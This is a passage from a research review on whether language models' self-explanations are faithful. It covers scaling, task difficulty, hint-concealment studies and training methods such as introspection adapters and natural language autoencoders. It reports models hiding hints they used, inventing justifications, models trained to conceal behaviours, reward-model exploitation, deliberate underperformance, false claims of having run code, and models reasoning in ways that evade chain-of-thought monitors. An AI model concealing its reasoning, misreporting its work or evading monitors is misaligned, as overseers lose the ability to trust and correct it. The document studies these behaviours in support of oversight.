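The strongest models' poor results weren't caused by trouble measuring distances. When asked to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, o3 was always right and both DeepSeek models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. But in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer, and the model often treated the classifier as a separate system. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the success rate of its edits only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, so confusion about whose answer to predict was not the main problem.

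### Helping others predict the model

The simulatability study by Mayne and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on newer models. It measures normalised gain, the share of an observer's prediction errors that the explanations eliminate.

| Family, from smallest to largest or most capable | Normalised gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | 11, 16, 24, 29, 34, 36% |
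| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) | 18, 37, 34, 35% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33, 34, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27, 34, 28% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31, 28% |

Qwen 3's explanations became more faithful with each increase in model size, although the last gain was small. The upward trend in Gemma 3 comes entirely from the difference between the two smallest models. The commercial models show no consistent trend.

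Fifteen per cent of the smallest Qwen model's explanations misled all five predictors, compared with 7 per cent of the largest one's. But for Gemini 3, the rate was 6 per cent for Flash and 8 per cent for the more capable Pro. On the driving dilemmas, the explanations of every Gemma 3 model, including the largest, made predictions worse.

The two remaining studies add little evidence for a trend in either direction. Parcalabescu and Frank estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation, then compared the two. They could neither detect nor rule out a relation between self-consistency and model size, although chat models were more self-consistent than their base models. Matton and colleagues' negative result rests on three models from two companies, and the models' scores are highly uncertain. All three models, not just the weakest, gave explanations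 that hid the influence of safety measures.

### Why do the results disagree?

Some of the results are compatible because they concern different abilities. A large model may rely less on written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues found, and still give explanations that help people predict its answers. It may also be good at reversing the sentiment of a film review but bad at finding the exact house size that would change its valuation of the house. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) also found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. When Parcalabescu and Frank applied several existing tests to the same models and data, the tests gave different results.

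Comparisons across companies also mix the effects of size and training. Explanations from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had a normalised gain of 37 per cent, while those from the Qwen 3 model of the same size had only 24 per cent. This difference is slightly larger than the improvement from the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparisons within a family reduce the problem, but companies do not publish the sizes of their commercial models, and models in a family may also differ in training.

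Whether a study finds an improvement also depends on the range of model sizes it tests. The studies with the clearest improvements include models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, some of which struggle with the task. Siegel and colleagues report that some of their smallest models could not format their answers correctly. The smallest model in the decision-boundary study had 27 billion parameters, so that study could not have detected an improvement among very small models.

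### Where does the improvement level off?

Kalyvas and colleagues' figure of 12 points per doubling in model size is an average over ranges where the success rate rose steeply and ranges where it barely changed. On film reviews, Llama 3's success rate rose by 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters (three doublings) but by less than 3 points between 8 and 70 billion (slightly more than three doublings). On the entailment task, the corresponding increases were 42 and 22 points, so the slowdown came later or was milder. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gained 2 points on one task and lost 1 on the other.

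A success rate above 90 per cent leaves little room for improvement, so the Qwen result may show only that the test had become too easy. An easy test cannot explain why simulatability levelled off, because even the best scores were far below the limit set by the randomness of models' answers. Mayne and colleagues conclude that weak models give weak explanations, but that past a modest threshold of capability, the quality of explanations is no longer related to model size.

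That threshold depends on the model family and the test. In simulatability, Gemma 3 had levelled off by 4 billion parameters, while Qwen 3 was still improving at 14 billion. Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that some improvement may continue beyond these sizes, at least on common-sense tasks. Someone choosing between models with 1 and 8 billion parameters therefore has good reason to expect better explanations from the larger one. For two capable models, a test on the intended task would be much more informative than their sizes.

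## Are explanations less faithful on harder tasks?

A harder task can make an explanation more faithful in one respect and less in another. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its working, the working helps to produce the answer. But a hard problem also gives the model more to leave out and more reason to invent a justification. In the best-known comparison, two models were less likely to mention hints they had used when the questions were harder. In other experiments, written reasoning influenced the answer more when the question was harder. Both results can be right, because a hard question may have a shortcut to an answer that the model can use without mentioning it.

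### Two opposed arguments

The necessity argument starts from the fact that a standard language model passes text through a fixed number of layers before writing each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete. It can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this necessity from a tendency to think aloud, which training could remove more easily. The argument has four steps.

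1. Some tasks require more dependent steps than the model can complete before writing its next token.
2. To solve such a task, the model must put intermediate results into its text.
3. The later steps use those results, so the text is a cause of the answer.
4. The text means to the model roughly what it means to a human reader, so it also describes that cause.

The second step applies only to a model that solves the task, because a model that guesses or copies doesn't need to work anything out. The fourth step could fail if a model learned to use words as a private code.

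The opposing argument is about what the text leaves out.

1. A harder task usually involves more facts and steps, and so more possible influences on the answer.
2. Training mostly rewards correct or convincing answers, which do not require a complete account of those influences.
3. A model that cannot find a good reason for an answer is more likely to rely on a guess or a cue, and then write a justification.
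4. Explanations of harder tasks will therefore omit or invent more.

The necessity argument and the opposing argument could both be right about the same answer, because the first concerns causal faithfulness and the second mainly concerns completeness. For example, a model might need a long written calculation to reduce four options to two, then choose between them because of a user's hint that it never mentions.

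### Hints on easier and harder questions

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the hint test, with six types of hint, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering.

| Type of hint | How it suggests an answer |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user reports that a Stanford professor favours it |
| Consistency | The conversation shows the model having already given it |
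| Visual pattern | A tick or black square marks it |
| Metadata | Data fields attached to the question contain it |
| Grader hacking | The prompt includes grading code that reveals it |
| Unethical information | The prompt says the model has gained unauthorised access to it |

As in other versions of the test, a switch to the suggested answer counted as using the hint, with a correction for chance switches.

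Averaged over the six types of hint, Claude disclosed using the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. The rates varied by type. When the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude disclosed using it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

Chen and colleagues compared MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with GPQA, a set of much harder science questions written by specialists. Claude's disclosure rate was 44 per cent lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32 per cent lower. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, because both models' reasoning was longer on average when it left out a hint than when it disclosed one. Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens compared with 1,440, and R1's about 6,000 compared with 4,740.

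Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning on difficult maths and coding problems would make a model's explanations more faithful. They thought it might teach the model to rely more on its written reasoning. The disclosure rate rose early in training, by a relative 63 per cent on MMLU and 41 per cent on GPQA, then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively.

These results are good evidence that explanations can become less complete on harder questions, but they don't count against the necessity argument. Copying a professor's answer takes no more work on a difficult chemistry question than on an easy history question. The harder question gives the model more reason to use the hint, but using it requires no more written reasoning. Disclosure may also fall for another reason. When a model knows the answer to an easy question, a hint for a different answer creates a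 conflict, which the model may discuss before switching. On a hard question, the model may have no firm answer for the hint to contradict.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and some leading models now ignore such hints. Luo and colleagues found that two small 2026 models still usually concealed them, but their study did not compare easier questions with harder ones.

### Contradictions and shortcuts without hints

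*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and asked the same question with the two things swapped in a separate conversation. The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one of the two questions.

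For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one response it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those 126 responses, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

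The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. To exclude chance errors, the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- This lean favoured the wrong answer to the question it got wrong more often.

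| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary mode | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of extended thinking | 0.04% |

An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. The remaining contradictions may not be evidence of unfaithfulness if the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls. But this can't explain the cases in which a model stated the same facts both times and changed its argument, which made up 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs in the median model.

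Most of these questions need only two facts and a comparison, so models can invent justifications even when little reasoning is required. The length of the reasoning had almost no relation to unfaithfulness (a correlation of 0.009). But when the researchers raised Claude's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. With the lower limit, Claude declined at least once to answer 27.1 per cent of the questions, usually because it lacked information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5 per cent, and for some questions Claude made up reasons for an answer instead of declining. These questions were hard because Claude lacked a fact, which more reasoning could not supply.

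Arcuschin and colleagues also studied 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. They looked for correct solutions containing a plainly illogical step that the model did not acknowledge. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. It showed no such examination, although its final answer, n = 1, was correct.

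In all three pairs of models from the same company, the one trained for extended reasoning took such shortcuts less often and solved more of the problems. DeepSeek R1, for instance, solved 172 problems, while the company's ordinary chat model solved 81. This fits the view that models invent more when a problem is harder for them, although the paired models also differ in training. The shortcuts recurred on particular problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65 per cent of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8 per cent overall.

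A model that answers correctly without a valid proof must have reached the answer some other way, such as by guessing from small cases. The researchers removed the questions whose answers were easiest to guess, but many Putnam problems are much harder to prove than to answer. As with the hints, the model may not have needed its written argument to answer the question, even though the question was hard.

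### When does the answer depend on the text?

A better test of the necessity argument varies how much work a hint requires. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication, across eleven models, of an effect first reported by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when they had to calculate something to use a hint, they wrote out the calculation. This suggests that the earlier models concealed hints partly because they could use them without writing out any steps. It doesn't show that models were more willing to disclose the harder hints, since they may have had no other way to use them.

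*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the dependence directly by altering a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Models ignored the alteration on easy questions and still answered correctly, but on hard questions they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. The effect varied sevenfold between MMLU subjects, although all the questions had the same format. Difficulty had a stronger effect on the weaker model.

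Across 28,584 altered responses, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8 per cent. These shares exclude the variation that the analysis could not explain, so they do not mean that difficulty predicts individual responses almost perfectly. Training for reasoning partly offset the effect of difficulty in a version of DeepSeek R1.

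A model might follow a false step on a hard question only because it cannot recognise the error. The altered text would then cause the answer, but the model's own unedited text might have less influence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) helps with this concern by leaving the reasoning unedited. At successive points in the text, the researchers used probes to predict the final answer, made the model answer immediately, and asked a separate monitor to infer the answer from the text alone.

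On MMLU questions, which mainly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could predict the answer. The model was writing reasoning for a conclusion it had already reached. On harder questions, all three measures improved together as the text progressed. This could happen even if the text did not affect the answer, but combined with the editing results, it makes a causal role much more likely. The pattern also resembles that of DeepThinkVLA, the robot model whose reasoning mattered most when the scene did not reveal its goal.

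### Why do maths and code score badly?

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) found low faithfulness scores in mathematics and programming. Written working is most useful in these subjects, so one might expect high scores there if necessary reasoning is more faithful. The researchers tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 7,186 problems, each paired with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. After recording a model's normal response, they placed the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning and let the model continue. They kept only the cases in which the argument opposed the model's original position.

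A response counts as faithful only if

RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′) = 1

o is the normal response and o′ is the response after the insertion. χ is 1 if the reasoning and answer support the same position throughout, or if the model identifies a reason for any change. κ is 1 if the insertion changed the position in the model's reasoning or its answer.

| Task | Faithful responses |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 24.2% |
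| Mathematics | 28.1% |
| Understanding a passage | 51.7% |
| Checking claims against tables | 57.9% |
| Judging research papers | 58.0% |
| Logic | 58.3% |
| Legal decisions | 70.2% |

Han and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of reasoning each task requires. A model has to fix a mathematical error to reach the right result, and it often does this without mentioning the error. A legal question may have several defensible answers, so a model can continue from the inserted argument without contradicting itself.

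This explanation is plausible, but two features of the test also matter. The mathematics problems came from MMLU and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Capable models may find many of these easy enough to solve without relying on the text, so under the necessity argument, we would expect them to ignore a flawed argument. The score also penalises a model for the good behaviour of openly pointing out the flaw and returning to its original answer, because κ is then 0. This behaviour should be most common where errors are easy to check, but the penalty can explain only part of the gap, since most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion rather than from lack of influence.

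The results do not show that explanations are consistently more or less faithful on harder tasks. After adjusting for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.31. Faithfulness can also differ greatly between models on the same problems. For example, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered faithfulness from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent in one 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent in another.

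### "Hard" depends on the model

A problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for its successor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without written text when pretraining, their initial training, has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Wang and colleagues call the ability an imperfect proxy for how easily people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, but they expect this monitoring to get harder as models improve.

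According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For the best model the institute had tested before, the figure was about 6 minutes.

Pretraining is also improving faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The models' prediction error (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If models' ability to reason without text keeps improving in step with pretraining, findings about which questions require written reasoning could become outdated within months.

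Developers can partly compensate by using a smaller model and having it write more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that such a model can match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor. It also reports that models tend to be easier to monitor when they reason for longer. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that responses that conceal a hint are longer than those that disclose it, because giving a model more room to reason can still make its text more informative on average.

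### Necessity is a better predictor than difficulty

One way to measure how much a model needs its text is to compare its accuracy with and without written reasoning:

N = P(correct with reasoning) − P(correct without reasoning)

Suppose reasoning raises a weaker model's accuracy on a type of problem from 30 to 90 per cent, and a stronger model's from 88 to 92 per cent. Necessity (N) is then 0.60 for the weaker model and 0.04 for the stronger one, so an error inserted into the reasoning should affect the weaker model more. N is close to zero for both on a research problem that neither can solve. Necessity can therefore rise with difficulty and then fall, which fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a medium-sized model relied on its reasoning most.

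N misses some causal influence. A model may follow its written reasoning to a wrong answer on a problem it could not have solved anyway, as happened with altered reasoning on hard questions. Researchers could instead measure how often writing out the reasoning changes the model's answer. But that is already close to measuring the text's effect, so finding that it predicts the effect would be less informative.

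The evidence that necessity predicts causal influence is fairly good for questions with short, checkable answers. Experiments with hints that require calculation, edited reasoning and probes all support this. Necessity also explains why a model can fail to mention a hint on a very hard question. The evidence is weaker for essays, long projects and other open-ended work. It is also mostly indirect, because studies usually use difficulty as a proxy for necessity. A stronger test would measure N for each model and question, then check whether it predicts the effect of editing the text better than difficulty does.

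Even if an auditor could predict perfectly whether an explanation influences a model's answer, this would not reveal what the explanation omits. If a model needs a long calculation to solve a problem, the auditor has good reason to check the calculation for errors, but should still test separately for a hint or bias that the model could have followed without writing it down.

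## Can models be trained to explain themselves faithfully?

Training can make models much better at reporting what influences their behaviour when the question names the possible influence. It has helped much less with open questions such as "Why did you do that?" Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's behaviour to train on, so researchers use substitutes.

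| Source of the training signal | What the model learns to produce | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that researchers planted | Reports of preferences or habits added by fine-tuning | Whether it can report causes that nobody planted |
| Interpretability tools | The tool's description or measurement | Whether the tool was right |
| Reruns of the model on edited inputs | Predictions of how its behaviour would change, or explanations that allow such predictions | Which internal process produced the change |
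| Reconstruction of an activation, without labels | Text from which another model can rebuild the activation | Whether each claim in the text is true |

### Reporting planted preferences

Researchers know what causes a behaviour if they put the cause there themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by fine-tuning them on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between two flats, while another, Thor, chose between refrigerators. Each type of option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the agent chose the option with the higher total

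score = Σ ωᵢ oᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never saw the weights.

The researchers then used the models' new choices to estimate which weights they had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

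| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

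The planted weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to them. The improvement on planted preferences is therefore good evidence that models can learn to report facts about their own choices that they have never seen written down.

The transfer to existing preferences is harder to interpret. When a model chooses a breakfast cereal on behalf of Jean Valjean, its choice probably follows common sense, and its report could too. Training might mainly have taught the models to express sensible judgements on the researchers' numerical scale. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning to make certain choices might itself lead a model to describe itself accordingly. The weights also summarise behaviour. A statistician could estimate them for a model that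 never calculates a weighted sum, so an accurate report of them does not show how the model reaches a decision.

### One adapter for many models

Developers often want to know what habits a model picked up during fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes many different fine-tuned models describe their own habits. They first made nearly 700 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One mentioned tidal pools in every context, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. They then trained the adapter on most of these versions at once to make whichever version it was attached to describe its own behaviour. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

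The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. This is substantial transfer, because the adapter's training included no models trained to deny their behaviour.

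The adapter transferred less well to causes shared by several behaviours. One test model had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training. It had 52 habits that served this aim, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the aim. In another test, models had learned to answer encoded harmful requests. With the adapter, they often reported that they would comply with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the encoding.

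The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them anyway. With a version of the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described such behaviour in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but other misbehaving models also described it in 15.8 per cent of theirs. A single report would therefore only about double the odds that a model was underperforming on purpose.

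The adapter seems to bring out information that the models already had. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. But the adapter learns to report general habits, and a model that correctly reports that it plays down fire risks may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

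### Learning from interpretability tools

Interpretability tools provide labels for model processes that researchers did not deliberately introduce. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of these labels in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

- **Feature descriptions.** A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into a large number of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. The label is a phrase for the inputs that activate a feature, such as "city names".
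- **Activation patching.** The researchers replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether the model's next word changed, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** They removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The label records whether the answer changed, and to what.

They fine-tuned a copy of each model to predict these labels for the unchanged original. The first row below is for Llama 3.1 8B and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

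| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions, similarity to the label (0 to 100) | 40.1 | 76.2 |
| Effect of activation patching, exactly right | 5.0% | 64.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint, exactly right | 8.9% | 83.4% |

Looking up the most similar feature in the training data scored only 58.5 on the first task, so the trained model was not simply doing that. Its skill also carried over from single features to whole activations. Li and colleagues scored these descriptions by having another model use them to predict where in a text the activation pattern would appear. The correlation between the predictions and the true pattern was 0.50 for the trained model and 0.43 for the best untrained attempt.

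Each label supports a different kind of claim. A feature description gives the inputs that activate a feature, but the model may not use that feature. The patching and hint labels record causal effects, but only for the intervention tested. A model that can predict what happens when a hint is removed may still fail to mention the hint when asked for its reasons.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a simpler tool that measures the influence of each word w in a text x. If the model's answer is y, the influence is

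I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w blanked out)

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers built three explanations from that word: one named it, one blanked it out, and one replaced it to reverse the answer ("I love waking up early"). They trained two versions of Llama 2 on these explanations and checked how often acting on a new explanation changed the model's answer.

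This share rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For instance, when the smaller model named the most important word in a tweet, its answer passed the test 30.0 per cent of the time after training, up from 12.0 per cent. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that most explanations were wrong, because many texts contain several words that support the same answer, so removing even the most influential one leaves the answer unchanged. On a sample of training texts, the labels passed the test only 34.2 per cent of the time.

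Training in one style of explanation also improved the others. A model that had learned to name the important word became better at editing the text to reverse its answer. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign that self-explanation improved more broadly, though the model could also have become better at spotting words that decide a text's sentiment for any reader.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

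A third source of labels is the model's own behaviour on a changed input. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the simulatability test into a training method.

1. Take a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and make a second version without it.
2. Have the model answer both versions, and keep its reasoning on the first.
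3. Show that reasoning to a second model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the answer to the other version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to be open about the cue, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

The method does not discourage the model from following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion in its reasons. After training, it still agreed, but first wrote that such behaviour is usually considered unacceptable and that it would adjust its answer to fit her view.

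The researchers scored the results by a measure that also counts false claims of influence:

G = √[recall × (1 − false alarm rate)]

Recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects from the reasoning. G is zero if a model's reasoning never mentions an influence or always mentions one. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. If the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent throughout, G would rise from 0.34 to 0.92.

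The gains were much smaller when the second question had no planted cue and was instead a related question written by a language model, for instance one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from more consistent answers, not from better reasoning text. With a cue, the explanation has one specific thing to mention, but a related question can depend on any of the principles and facts behind the first answer.

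Training improved reasoning about new cues that favoured an answer, but not about cues that discouraged one, such as a label marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G rose from 34 to 72 per cent on favouring cues but only from 53 to 57 per cent on discouraging ones. A model that had learned to report whatever changed its answer should have improved on both. Hase and Potts link the failure to language models' known difficulties with negation. They also trained separately on cues and on related questions, and found that neither skill carried over to the other. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the word-insertion test in a similar way, and it too depends on a cause that the researchers inserted.

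### Finding the causes of surprising behaviour

Planted cues are artificial, but random edits to ordinary prompts are rarely informative. Most either leave the answer unchanged or change it in an obvious way, as when "France" becomes "Germany" in a question about capitals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that searches for informative edits.

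1. **Sample.** The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them with 5 to 15 edits, running the original model again after each.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

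In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the function returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to assume a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

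Each investigation yields a written explanation and a set of measured outcomes. The researchers treat only the outcomes as ground truth, because the explanations are often persuasive but may be partly wrong or leave out important causes. They label the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. They discard the cases in between to make the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never appear to change the rate by 50.

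### Why does predicting one edit transfer better?

Karvonen and colleagues trained models in two ways, using both products of these investigations. In the first, they gave the model its own earlier response and trained it to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether its description would change if someone renamed the inputs. In the second, they trained it to write the whole explanation.

Training on yes-or-no questions made both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B better at predicting the effects of edits in every setting tested: new conversations, simulated conversations from a different source, and the hint test, which was not used in training. On the new conversations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so its improvement did not depend on help from a stronger model.

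Training on written explanations transferred much less. In the hint test, the researchers asked the model why it had given its answer and checked whether it mentioned the hint more often when the hint had affected the answer. The larger model's score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the smaller model's score hardly changed. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse.

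Several differences between the tasks probably contribute. The yes-or-no question supplies the possible cause, so the model only has to judge it. To answer an open question about a hint, the model must first think of the hint, which untrained models almost never mention. The labels also differ in quality, since the yes-or-no labels record what happened and the reports record an investigator's interpretation. A yes-or-no answer earns credit only if it is correct, whereas a model that imitates a long report gets most of its credit for the wording. The reports also describe results of experiments that the model has not run when it answers, so imitating them could teach it to make results up.

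The task that transfers best is the less useful one, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

### A separate observer

*Would this change your answer?* trains the model to answer as itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role, the observer, which uses the same network as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never sees these exchanges. For example, Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that no code had run.

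The observer first learns from two kinds of question. In one, it predicts facts about the assistant's next response, and the researchers check its predictions against five sampled responses. In the other, it reads a response and infers the hidden instruction the assistant was following, such as to speak like a pirate. In a second stage, the observer outputs the probability that the assistant would show a particular behaviour after a CHIVE-style edit. Training penalises the squared difference between that probability and the actual rate in new samples.

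The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tests. On average, it ranked a response that showed the misbehaviour above one that didn't 90.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 77.6 per cent when they asked the assistant directly and 82.8 per cent when a more capable outside model read the conversation. After the training, the figure for asking the assistant directly rose to 89.2 per cent.

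Most of this success seems to come from the first stage. An observer trained only on the two simpler kinds of question reached 90.4 per cent. The second stage taught the observer to reason before answering, but it scored only 82.3 per cent when it did, possibly because stating a single number loses information. The tests covered one model and only questions with two possible answers, so they support using the observer to check for a known type of misbehaviour, but not yet to explain an unfamiliar one in its own words.

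### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All of these methods require someone to decide what to ask. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, need neither questions nor labels. They consist of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

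L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that conveys nothing scores 0, and one that allows a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

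This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During further training, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss, so developers may not need to train a new one after every change.

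### Is the text informative?

The best evidence comes from cases where the descriptions led researchers to something they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for faulty training data and found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

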